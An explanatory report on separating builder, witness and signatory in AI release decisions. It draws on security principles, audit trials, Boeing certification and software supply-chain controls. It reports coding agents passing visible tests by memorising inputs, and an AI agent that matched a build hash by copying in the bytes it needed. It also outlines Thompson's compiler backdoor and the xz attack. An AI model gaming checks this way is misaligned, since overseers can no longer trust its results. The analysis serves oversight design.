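# Separation of duties in AI release approval: who builds, who checks and who signs

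## What does separation of duties mean in a release decision?

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive process. Accountants use it to guard money, banks to guard vaults and armed forces to guard weapons.

In AI the sensitive process is release, the point at which a developer lets other people use a system. The developer releases one exact version of the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the code around them, the settings and the safeguards. Until someone approves it, that version is a release candidate. Retraining the model or loosening a safeguard creates a new candidate, and evidence about the old one may no longer apply. Someone has to decide whether the evidence about the candidate is good enough. Separation of duties splits up that decision so that the people who made the candidate do not also decide whether to release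 it.

### From bookkeeping to computer security

The standard example from bookkeeping is a purchase, which has four steps: authorising the order, recording that the goods arrived, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who does all four can order from a company that does not exist, record a delivery that never came and send the money to a friend. If a different person does each step, the same fraud requires collusion. Honest mistakes are also more likely to be caught, because the invoice clerk's records have to agree with the warehouse's.

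In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* included the idea among eight design principles for keeping people from reading or altering stored information without authority. The principle, which the paper calls separation of privilege and credits to a 1973 observation by Roger Needham, is that a lock that takes two keys is more robust than a lock that takes one. The owner can give the two keys to different people, programs or organisations, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. The paper's examples are a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two different people both give the correct command.

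That list starts with accidents, so the principle is useful even where everyone is honest. It also depends on different people holding the keys. Two keys held by one person protect about as well as one key, and a release form with two signature boxes is no better if the same manager signs both. Saltzer and Schroeder considered a violation of their principles a sign of possible trouble that calls for a careful look at the design, rather than a breach of an absolute rule.

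Both holders of a two-key lock can turn their keys without having examined anything. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, a 1987 paper by David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, comes closer to the problem of release. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry less about secrecy than about integrity, meaning that nobody alters the books improperly. In their model, users can change important data only through approved procedures, such as a payment routine, and somebody has to certify each procedure by checking that it leaves the data in a valid state. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it, since otherwise they could approve a flawed payment routine and then exploit the flaw.

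Taken literally, this rule separates certifying from running, but release approval needs to separate certifying from building. The same reasoning applies, because whoever judges a thing should not gain from judging it wrongly. The exact rules have proved less essential than this reasoning. Nash and Poland later described a commercial product, widely used to protect financial transactions, that had a sensible policy including separation of duty but did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules or the US government's criteria for trusted computer systems.

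The principle's current official form is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for federal agencies and others. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it will separate, and to set access permissions on its systems to match. NIST says the purpose is to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". In its example, the staff who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit. Otherwise, someone could grant himself access and then alter the log to hide it.

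AC-5 lets each organisation decide which duties to list for separation. An AI developer could therefore document the separation of its payroll duties, leave release approval off the list, and still meet the wording. A 2025 update to the catalogue did not change AC-5. NIST has a project to adapt the catalogue to AI, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The name follows a September 2026 executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". In October 2026, controls for AI developers were still one of the project's proposed use cases.

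### Builder, witness and signatory

A release decision has three roles, and each produces something different.

The builder is the person, team or AI agent that produced the release candidate. The builder hands over the candidate with claims about it. A useful claim is specific enough that a check could show it is false, unlike "the model is safe."

The witness is a party other than the builder that reproduces a result about the candidate and reports what it found as evidence about the claims. It does not approve the release, and there is a good case that it should not fix the candidate either. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) propose nearly the same division for software that AI agents write, with a builder, a verifier and a human who decides. They bar the verifier from fixing the defects it finds because, they argue, a verifier that makes repairs has become a second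 builder.

The signatory is the named human who has the authority to approve or refuse the release and is accountable for that decision. The same person must have both the authority and the accountability. An employee who will take the blame for a bad release but cannot stop it is not a signatory, and neither is a committee that can stop it but has no member who answers for allowing it. Computer security has long linked the two. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder define a "principal" as the entity that receives authorisations, and conclude that it is the unit of accountability.

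When approval rests only on the builder's own evidence and judgement, the builder has self-certified, and no one else checks for what the builder overlooked before the decision is made.

The running example in this report is a developer's claim that its release candidate complies with at most 10% of a fixed class of harmful requests. Complying means giving the requested help. The class is fixed because the developer wrote down beforehand which requests belong to it and cannot change that definition after seeing how the model behaves. The claim covers the whole class, but the developer tests it on a sample of 200 requests. This test is an evaluation, which is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do.

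The builder is the team that trained the candidate and ran the test. The witness might be another team in the company or an outside firm. Its task is independent reproduction, which means obtaining the claimed result again without relying on the builder's people, tools or reasoning. The signatory, who might be a senior executive, reads the builder's claim and the witness's report, then approves or refuses the release.

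Even if the claim is true, a model that keeps within the 10% limit may still help with one harmful request in ten. The signatory has to accept or refuse this residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The witness can establish how often the model complies, but no test can determine whether one in ten is tolerable for this model and these users.

The signatory seldom gets a single number on its own, and in many safety-critical industries the numbers arrive as part of a safety case.

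A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is a type of assurance case, which Sion and April describe as a claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting the two. The 10% claim would be one part of a larger safety case, and whoever assesses that case has to weigh the argument as well as the test result.

### How independent is the witness?

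A witness who shares the builder's office, software and boss may have little independence beyond being a different person. Engineers of critical software have worked on this problem for decades under the name of independent verification and validation. Verification checks that a product matches its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. The main standard is IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body. Its current edition is IEEE (2025). An annex to the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) divides independence into three kinds.

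Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own test tools, or they first test any shared tool for errors that could hide errors in the product. In the 200-request example, a technically independent witness would work out for itself which replies count as complying. If it borrowed the builder's scoring program, it would check the program before trusting its scores.

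Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to an organisation separate from the project's developers and managers. They choose what to test, how and when. They report their findings to the developers and the project's management at the same time, without needing a developer's approval first. In the example, the builder could not choose which requests the witness tries, or see the report early and ask for changes.

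Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget. Without it, a project that is running late can take the checkers' money to finish the product. The developers could also limit the checking without disputing any findings, by cutting the checkers' computing time in the week before launch.

An organisation can have one kind of independence without the others. A committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s described an example in National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but it lacked financial independence because the programme paid for part of its checking. The committee's example of full independence was the US Navy's Trident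 submarine programme, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and a separate one checked it. According to NASA's *IV&V Services Overview*, a directorate that supports the whole agency now funds NASA's central verification programme, though projects may also buy the programme's services directly.

IEEE names five common arrangements and grades each on the three kinds of independence.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
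|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the product | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
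| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working inside the development process | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

By these grades, a safety team that tests its own company's model would usually count as internal. An outside firm would rate as more independent, but how much more depends on details that a job title or a contract may not reveal. IEEE rates the modified form, for example, as fully independent financially because the checkers have a separate budget. The Shuttle committee looked at much the same arrangement and objected that checkers and developers drew their direction and funding from one organisation. The committee's view seems more convincing, since whoever can set a separate budget can usually also cut it.

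More independence has drawbacks as well as benefits. Air Force representatives told the committee that independent checkers had caught errors everyone else would have missed, and that having a capable team present made developers more careful. They also said that the further the checkers were from daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could act on them. This is practitioners' testimony without measurements, but the trade-off is believable because outsiders have to learn a system that insiders already know. IEEE therefore keeps the classical form mostly for software whose failure could cause deaths, the loss of a mission or very large social or financial losses. NASA remarks that most project teams think ordinary checking is enough and do not see what independence adds.

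### Code review and government licences

Two more familiar kinds of approval are easy to confuse with approving a release.

Code review, in which a second programmer reads a proposed change before it joins the shared code, is separation of duties on a small scale. The reviewer judges whether the change is correct and well made, and a busy team may do this dozens of times a day. A signatory has to decide whether the evidence about the whole candidate justifies letting people use it, and sound reviews of each change are not enough to decide that. Reviewers could approve every line of the code that trained a model and still not know how many of the 200 harmful requests it would comply with, because that behaviour comes from the weights, which nobody can read line by line. Sion and April argue that even for ordinary programs, human control has to move from the code to the evidence about the code,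 because agents now write code faster than people can read it.

A government licence is permission from the state, and releasing a product without a required one is illegal. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, even if the manufacturer is convinced the drug is ready. Release approval, as used here, is the developer's own decision, and the signatory usually works for the developer. A product can need both. A licence would not oblige a company to release anything, so a signatory could still refuse a candidate that a regulator had approved. Where the law requires no licence, nobody outside the company has to agree to the release.

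## Why should the builder not certify its own system?

A developer that certifies its own release may do so honestly and reach the right answer. There are still four reasons for caution:

- The builder usually gains from approval.
- If the builder used a test during development, the score partly reflects its efforts to pass that test.
- If the builder misunderstood the requirement, the same misunderstanding probably shaped both the system and its tests.
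- A builder who understood everything and built the system correctly will still have tested only what it thought of.

Only the first has to do with motives, so a builder's reputation for honesty does not answer the other three.

### The builder gains from approval

A team that has spent months on a model wants people to use it, and its bonuses may depend on the launch date. These incentives can bias the evidence even if nobody lies. The team can investigate every bad result until it finds an excuse, accept every good result at once, and stop testing when the numbers look right.

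Some of the best evidence on how much such incentives matter comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year randomised trial with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. The scheme had safeguards on paper. For example, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

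The researchers moved about half of the trial's 473 plants to a new system. They picked each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000.

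Towards the end, the researchers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the re-check readings were over the limit. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

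The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms signing up. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the average effect depends on a few control plants with extreme readings. When Duflo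 and colleagues capped the highest readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The Gujarat auditors worked for outside firms whose main tie to a plant was that it hired and paid them, yet false reports were routine. A team that judges its own model has a closer tie than that. It is unclear from the trial which reform did the most good, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but that comparison was not randomised. An AI company that moves its testers to a separate department has copied only one part of the package, and perhaps not the most important part. Re-checking an AI model may also be harder than re-measuring smoke from a chimney, because people can disagree about whether a model's answer was harmful.

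Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice. India's national audit rules of 2025 also require random assignment and bar auditors from having financial ties to the projects they audit, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. However, the rules leave fees to any guidelines the central government may issue and do not address the conflict of interest that payment can create, as Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) pointed out.

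### Tests used in development become targets

Even a builder with nothing to gain from approval can report misleading test results if it used the same tests to decide when the system was finished.

Sion and April describe how this happens with coding agents. An agent writes a program, runs the tests it can see, repairs the failures and stops when everything passes. Far more programs can pass those tests than actually meet the specification, and nothing in the process pushes the agent towards the smaller group. They define the evaluation gap as

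gap = P(passes the visible tests) − P(passes the hidden tests),

where the hidden tests come from the same specification but the builder never sees them. A positive gap means that the visible results overstate how good the system is. They cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which leading coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests for large programs and then failed hidden tests that combined several features. Some of the programs had simply memorised the test inputs.

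A builder can produce the same kind of gap by picking the best of several versions. Suppose it trains ten variants of a model, each with a true pass rate of 70%, so that there is no real difference in quality between them. It tests each variant on 100 items. Chance alone makes a variant's score vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If the ten scores vary independently, the highest will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate. The expected best score is therefore

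70 + 1.54 × 4.6 ≈ 77%.

The builder recorded every result accurately, but the 77% it reports for the highest-scoring variant is too high. That variant would average 70% on 100 fresh items. The bias is smaller if the variants tend to fail on the same items, because their scores then rise and fall together.

Suppose the builder in the running example tests ten variants on 200 requests each, and every variant has a true compliance rate of 12%, above the 10% limit. The lowest measured rate will be about 8.5% on average, and more than nine times in ten at least one variant will appear to meet the limit. A witness can remove the bias from choosing the lowest rate by drawing fresh requests after the builder has chosen its candidate.

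AI companies have been able to pick results this way on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. People compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies were privately testing many variants and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. To see how much scores could differ by luck alone, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between the two scores. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

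In *Our response*, Arena's organisers disputed the size of the problem. They pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical submissions overlapped. They also objected that a simulation in which private testing added 100 points used an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. Arena probably has the stronger argument about size, especially as *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. But the overlapping margins do not refute the charge of selection, because a company can still benefit from publishing the higher of two scores that differ only by chance.

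Singh and several co-authors worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They also tested the effect of training on Arena's leaderboard data. Increasing that data's share of a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result does not measure gains on the leaderboard itself. The result is still a good example of a model improving much more at a test than at the work the test is supposed to represent.

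Arena has since changed how it presents the scores, but its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private variants. Arena shares each company's results only with that company. If the company then releases one of the models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. In 2025 Arena had planned to mark scores this way only when more than ten models had been in private testing at once. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a published cap, perhaps three variants at a time, and permanent publication of every score. The new votes reduce the bias in the winning variant's score, but the public still cannot see how many other variants the company tested.

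### Shared misreadings and missing tests

New test items do not help if the builder has misunderstood what it should be testing. Sion and April point out that a builder forms one interpretation of the specification and then writes both the program and the tests from it. If that interpretation is wrong, the program can pass every test and still not meet the requirement.

In the running example, suppose the company's rule counts any useful step towards a harmful goal as compliance, but the builder thinks only complete instructions count. The builder trains the model to withhold complete instructions, and its scoring program counts partial help as a refusal. The measured compliance rate might be 4%. Testing 20,000 requests instead of 200 would make that figure more precise, but it would still leave out partial help. This is a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause defeats two or more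 checks at once.

A witness can catch the error only if it is technically independent enough to work from the original rule. It can also misread the rule in its own way and report a fault where there is none. Resolving the disagreement takes time, but someone then has to go back to the rule and decide what it means.

The last argument applies even if the builder understood and followed the rule. In Sion and April's experiment on coding agents, the builder's programs were correct, but its tests missed faults that the researchers had planted in altered copies. Weak tests are a problem even when the program is correct, because the signatory can judge it only by the test results, which would look the same if an untested part were broken. A later change could also break that part without any test failing. In the running example, a builder that writes all 200 requests in English learns little about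 how the model responds to the same requests in Bengali.

This is a weaker reason to disqualify the builder than the others, because a witness also tests only what it thinks of. The witness helps to the extent that it thinks of different things. The argument supports adding the witness's evidence to the builder's, but not discarding the builder's.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an airliner before it can carry passengers, but delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. FAA (2026) describes the Boeing unit that does this as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". Boeing's ordinary engineers supply data, the unit decides whether the data meet the rules, and the FAA supervises the unit. The unit's members legally act for the FAA, but they are not financially independent of Boeing, which employs and pays them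 (*FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a commentary on the aviation blog View from the Wing).

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Investigators found that MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, contributed to both crashes.

An 18-month inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX by a committee of the House of Representatives criticised the conflict of interest in having Boeing employees do the FAA's work. It also found that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. In their report, the committee's Democratic majority staff blamed wrong technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and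 "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reported that production pressure was another of the main factors.

In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the transport department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Although the FAA had signed the approval, its approval of that part of the aircraft rested largely on Boeing's judgement. If a safety assessment starts from the same wrong assumptions as the design, adding a second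 signature will not reveal them.

Delegation was only one cause. The inspector general also criticised poor communication and FAA guidance that did not properly cover adding new technology to an old aircraft model. Either problem could have misled the FAA's own engineers too.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made what Aviacionaldia (2025) calls sweeping reforms of aircraft certification. The Act kept delegation, but the FAA must now approve new members of the company units that certify aircraft designs, and a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer breaks the law by interfering with a unit's work.

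The FAA has also taken back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for some aircraft. These certificates are separate from design approval and confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA began issuing them itself for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the larger 787 in 2022, because of production faults. Officials tried to return the job to Boeing in 2023, but the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria, according to View from the Wing. In January 2024, a 737 MAX 9 with four missing bolts had an emergency in mid-air, and the FAA's head admitted that earlier oversight had been too lenient.

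From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. After eight months, the FAA had found comparable production quality whether it or Boeing issued them. Boeing has again issued all of these certificates since 20 July 2026, while the FAA continues to inspect production and audit the company.

The alternating weeks were a sensible test and a rare direct comparison of a builder's approvals with a regulator's. The result counts in Boeing's favour, but Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the weeks and so had good reason to be careful. Checking that an aircraft matches its design is also a narrower job than judging whether the design is safe, and the failure with the MAX was in judging the design. Boeing still cannot approve new versions of the MAX, such as the MAX 7 and MAX 10, on its own.

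### What self-assessment is good for

The FAA keeps delegating because Boeing knows more about its aircraft and has far more people. View from the Wing estimates that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing at least 40,000 engineers, and argues that the agency could never reproduce the company's expertise. When the FAA gave Boeing back part of the certificate work in 2025, it also argued that delegation would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly (FAA, 2025). A regulator that spends its time on final paperwork may miss a fault it could have seen on the production line.

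AI developers can make a similar case. The builder knows what went into the training data, which safeguards caused problems and how earlier versions failed. It can run a new test the same afternoon, while an outside evaluator may first need a contract, secure access to the model and computing time. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, says that internal evaluations benefit from better access and were then more mature than independent ones. It also reports an industry concern that companies will examine themselves less thoroughly if they must publish their findings. Some laws also let developers assess their own systems. NTIA nevertheless judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, partly because organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be.

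Better knowledge and access are good reasons for the builder to test its system first, but not for its results to go unchecked. Cost is the stronger objection, because repeating every test might double the bill and delay the release. But a check does not have to repeat every test. The Gujarat re-checks covered only a fifth of the readings, and the auditors did not know which ones.

### Three ways to write the ban

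A company that wants to forbid self-certification still has to decide what to do with the builder's evidence.

The strictest rule is that the builder's evidence never counts, so the witness has to establish every claim from scratch. This solves all four problems where the builder is concerned, but it wastes what the builder knows. It also discards unfavorable results along with favorable ones, which makes little sense. If the builder reports that its own model complied with 30% of the harmful requests, the report goes against the builder's interest, and the signatory should take it seriously without waiting for confirmation.

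A more lenient rule accepts the builder's evidence but does not let the builder approve the release. NTIA recommends a similar rule, under which auditors should check for an internal review by a decision-maker who has enough power and was not directly involved in development. The rule takes little effort to adopt, and it takes the final decision away from the people with the most to gain, but it does much less about the other problems. The 77% score from the best of ten variants is just as misleading to an independent signatory. Being separate from Boeing did not make up for the FAA's poor understanding of the MCAS assessments.

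Sion and April propose a rule between these, under which the signatory may use the builder's results but an important claim also needs support from someone else. This seems the best of the three for claims that could change the decision, because it keeps the builder's knowledge and still requires an independent check. The rule must apply to each important claim separately. Otherwise, a company could commission a brief outside check of something easy and rely on its own tests for the rest. For the 10% claim, the builder's 200 results could go into the file, but the signatory could not approve the release until a witness had written new requests from the original definition, run them on the chosen candidate and scored the replies itself.

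## How do software release pipelines stop one party from shipping alone?

A company can forbid builders to approve their own work, but builders who have the password to the release server can still release it alone. Software companies have long had this problem with ordinary programs. Instead of relying on employees to remember the rule, the more careful companies release through a pipeline, an automated series of steps that takes a change from a programmer's laptop to the customer, set up so that nobody can complete every step alone.

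The main industry specification for such pipelines is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). It ranks protections in levels so that a company can adopt them gradually. One set of levels covers building, which converts human-readable source code into a program that computers can run. The current version, 1.2, added a set for writing and reviewing source code (SLSA, 2025).

### From a proposed change to a release

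Suppose a programmer at a bank wants the payments program to send him a cent from every transfer.

The programmer's first obstacle is review. At the top source level, two trusted people must agree to every change in the official code. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The programmer counts as one of the two, so he needs a colleague's approval. That approval applies only to the final version of the change, so he cannot get a harmless edit approved and then add the extra line.

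Exceptions weaken this rule. In one of SLSA's examples, a company exempts documentation from review, and an attacker submits a malicious program named help.md. SLSA advises removing such exceptions and having two people review even the changes that robots write. But its source requirements let an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a tool that updates outdated components. The stricter advice seems better for any robot that writes new code, because a programmer who can influence the robot can propose a change from its account and approve it from his own.

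The programmer could also tamper with the finished program instead of the source. To prevent this, the bank builds its software on a hosted service rather than on programmers' machines. At the highest build level, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from any instructions the programmer supplies.

The service then signs a record, called provenance, of what it built, how, and from which inputs. The record identifies the program by its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the program's contents. Changing a single bit of the program changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

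Provenance protects nobody unless someone checks it. The last step is therefore a gate, which refuses to deploy a program unless

- a build service that the bank trusts signed the record,
- the hash in the record matches the program, and
- the source and build settings are the ones the bank expects.

The programmer can build a doctored copy at home, but he cannot get it through the gate without a matching record.

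Administrators are harder to stop. SLSA describes one who switches off the review rule, makes a change and switches the rule back on. It recommends two-person approval for administrators' actions and logging those actions. If a control lapses, the organisation has to restart its claim of continuous enforcement from a later version of the code.

The build service is another weak point. The attackers who compromised the software company SolarWinds put an implant on its build platform that added malicious code during each build, so reviewing the source could not have revealed it. SLSA's highest build level makes such an attack harder for an outsider, but it does not protect against a malicious insider who runs the platform.

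### Requiring several signatures

A pipeline can rely less on any single service or person by requiring several of them to sign for the same step. The *in-toto* framework (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) can enforce this across the whole pipeline.

The project's owner writes and signs a layout, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each step and the number of signatures each step needs. The person or machine that carries out a step signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output files. Before installation, the customer's software checks the signatures and checks that the files coming out of one step are the same files going into the next, so an attacker cannot swap a file between steps.

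If a step has a threshold of *k*, at least *k* authorised parties must carry it out and report the same results. If the build has a threshold of two, someone who steals one builder's key cannot get a tampered program accepted.

Torres-Arias and colleagues compared the framework with 30 past attacks and concluded that three real deployments could have addressed between 83% and 100% of them. They designed the framework and already knew how the attacks had worked, so it would probably address a smaller share of future attacks.

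The damage from stolen keys depends on which step the keys belong to. Someone with enough of the testers' keys can report that failed tests passed, which the paper calls a "fake-check". Someone with the project owner's keys can replace the layout and remove the tests. The framework also enforces whatever layout the owner writes, even a bad one. According to the specification, in-toto (2023), an owner may write a layout with no code review, and the design assumes that no two developers collude or fall for the same deception.

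### Comparing independent builds

Two builders who report the same hash have each produced the program separately, which is a stronger check than both signing the same form. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and instructions always produce a bit-for-bit identical program. Many builds are not reproducible; for example, a program may contain the time it was compiled or the name of a folder on the builder's computer. Developers have to remove such differences before comparing hashes.

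A doctored copy of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, could steal its users' money, so several people compile each release from source and publish signed lists of the resulting files' hashes in a public repository. Bitcoin Optech's *Reproducible builds* explains that users then do not have to trust any one person or computer to produce the program.

Debian, a volunteer-maintained free operating system, made reproducibility a condition of release in 2026. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software would stop new packages from advancing towards the next version if they could not be reproduced. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that more than 98% of the builds for that version were already reproducible. Gevers later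 added that some packages would need exceptions.

SLSA does not require reproducible builds. It points out that the same attack may compromise all rebuilders if they run the same pipeline software. Requiring them would also mean that a company with secret source code had to show the code to outsiders or pay for several independent build systems of its own.

Bitcoin Core's builders use a system called Guix to control the build environment. A Bitcoin developer tested how much their matching hashes depended on this shared tool by building the program with Nix, a separately constructed system. *Matching Hashes* (0xB10C, 2026) reports that the result was identical to the official program for one type of computer. A match between different tools is better evidence than another match from Guix, because a fault in Guix would be less likely to affect both.

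However, the AI agent that did most of the work was trying to match the official hash, and it got past some obstacles by inserting the bytes it needed. The replacements that 0xB10C mentions seem to be labels and a checksum, not program instructions, so the match is still some evidence about the rest of the program, though not about the bytes the agent copied in. 0xB10C had not reviewed the agent's roughly 80 changes, which may include other shortcuts.

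### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave a well-known example of a fault in shared tools in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He explained how to hide a backdoor where no one reading the source code would find it. The attack uses the compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program. An earlier copy of the compiler usually compiles each new one.

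1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. He adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. He compiles this source and installs the resulting compiler.
4. He restores the original source.

The installed compiler is still corrupted even though its source is now clean, and anyone who uses it to recompile that source gets another corrupted compiler. Ten people can rebuild the login program with copies of this compiler and get matching hashes, even though every build contains the backdoor.

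David A. Wheeler published a way to detect the attack in 2005, called diverse double-compiling, and developed it further in a 2009 doctoral dissertation. It needs a second compiler, preferably one written by different people. Let *s* be the source of the suspect compiler *A*, let *T* be the second compiler, and write *C*(*s*) for the program that a compiler *C* produces from *s*. The checker compiles the same source twice:

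*X* = *T*(*s*)

*Y* = *X*(*s*)

and then tests whether *Y* = *A*, bit for bit.

*X* will usually contain different bytes from *A*, because *T* and *A* translate source code differently. But if *T* works properly, *X* does what the source *s* specifies. When *X* compiles *s*, its output *Y* should therefore be identical to what an untampered copy of *A* would produce. An untampered compiler that was built from its own source reproduces itself when it compiles that source, so *Y* should equal *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's hidden code and *T* does not, *Y* will lack that code and will not match *A*.

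Checking whether *A*(*s*) = *A* would not work, because the corrupted compiler also reproduces itself. Using *T* makes the check a materially different method that does not share the original's likely sources of error. *T* can even contain its own backdoor, as long as that backdoor does not affect this compilation. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways.

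Wheeler formally proved the method's logic and tried it on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC. One was a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted, and the method detected the corruption. Randomness in compilation can also make the comparison fail, so a failure does not prove an attack. A successful comparison shows only that the compiler matches its source, so it would not reveal malicious code in the source itself.

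### The xz backdoor

For years a volunteer named Lasse Collin worked largely alone to maintain XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. From 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful changes. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February and March 2024 released two versions with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login service.

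Most of the controls described above would have had trouble with this attack:

- **Signatures.** Jia Tan was authorised to sign releases, so the signatures were valid.
- **Reproducible builds.** Anyone who compiled the released source faithfully got the same backdoor.
- **Diverse double-compiling.** The compiler was honest.
- **Two-person review.** This might have helped, but the malicious code was disguised as compressed test data that a reviewer could not read, and the likely reviewer was an overstretched volunteer who trusted Jia Tan.

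A provenance check had the best chance of stopping the attack. The script that activated the hidden code was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, so an archive built automatically from the repository would have left it out. But Jia Tan could also change the repository, and might have put the script there, where it was more likely to be discovered.

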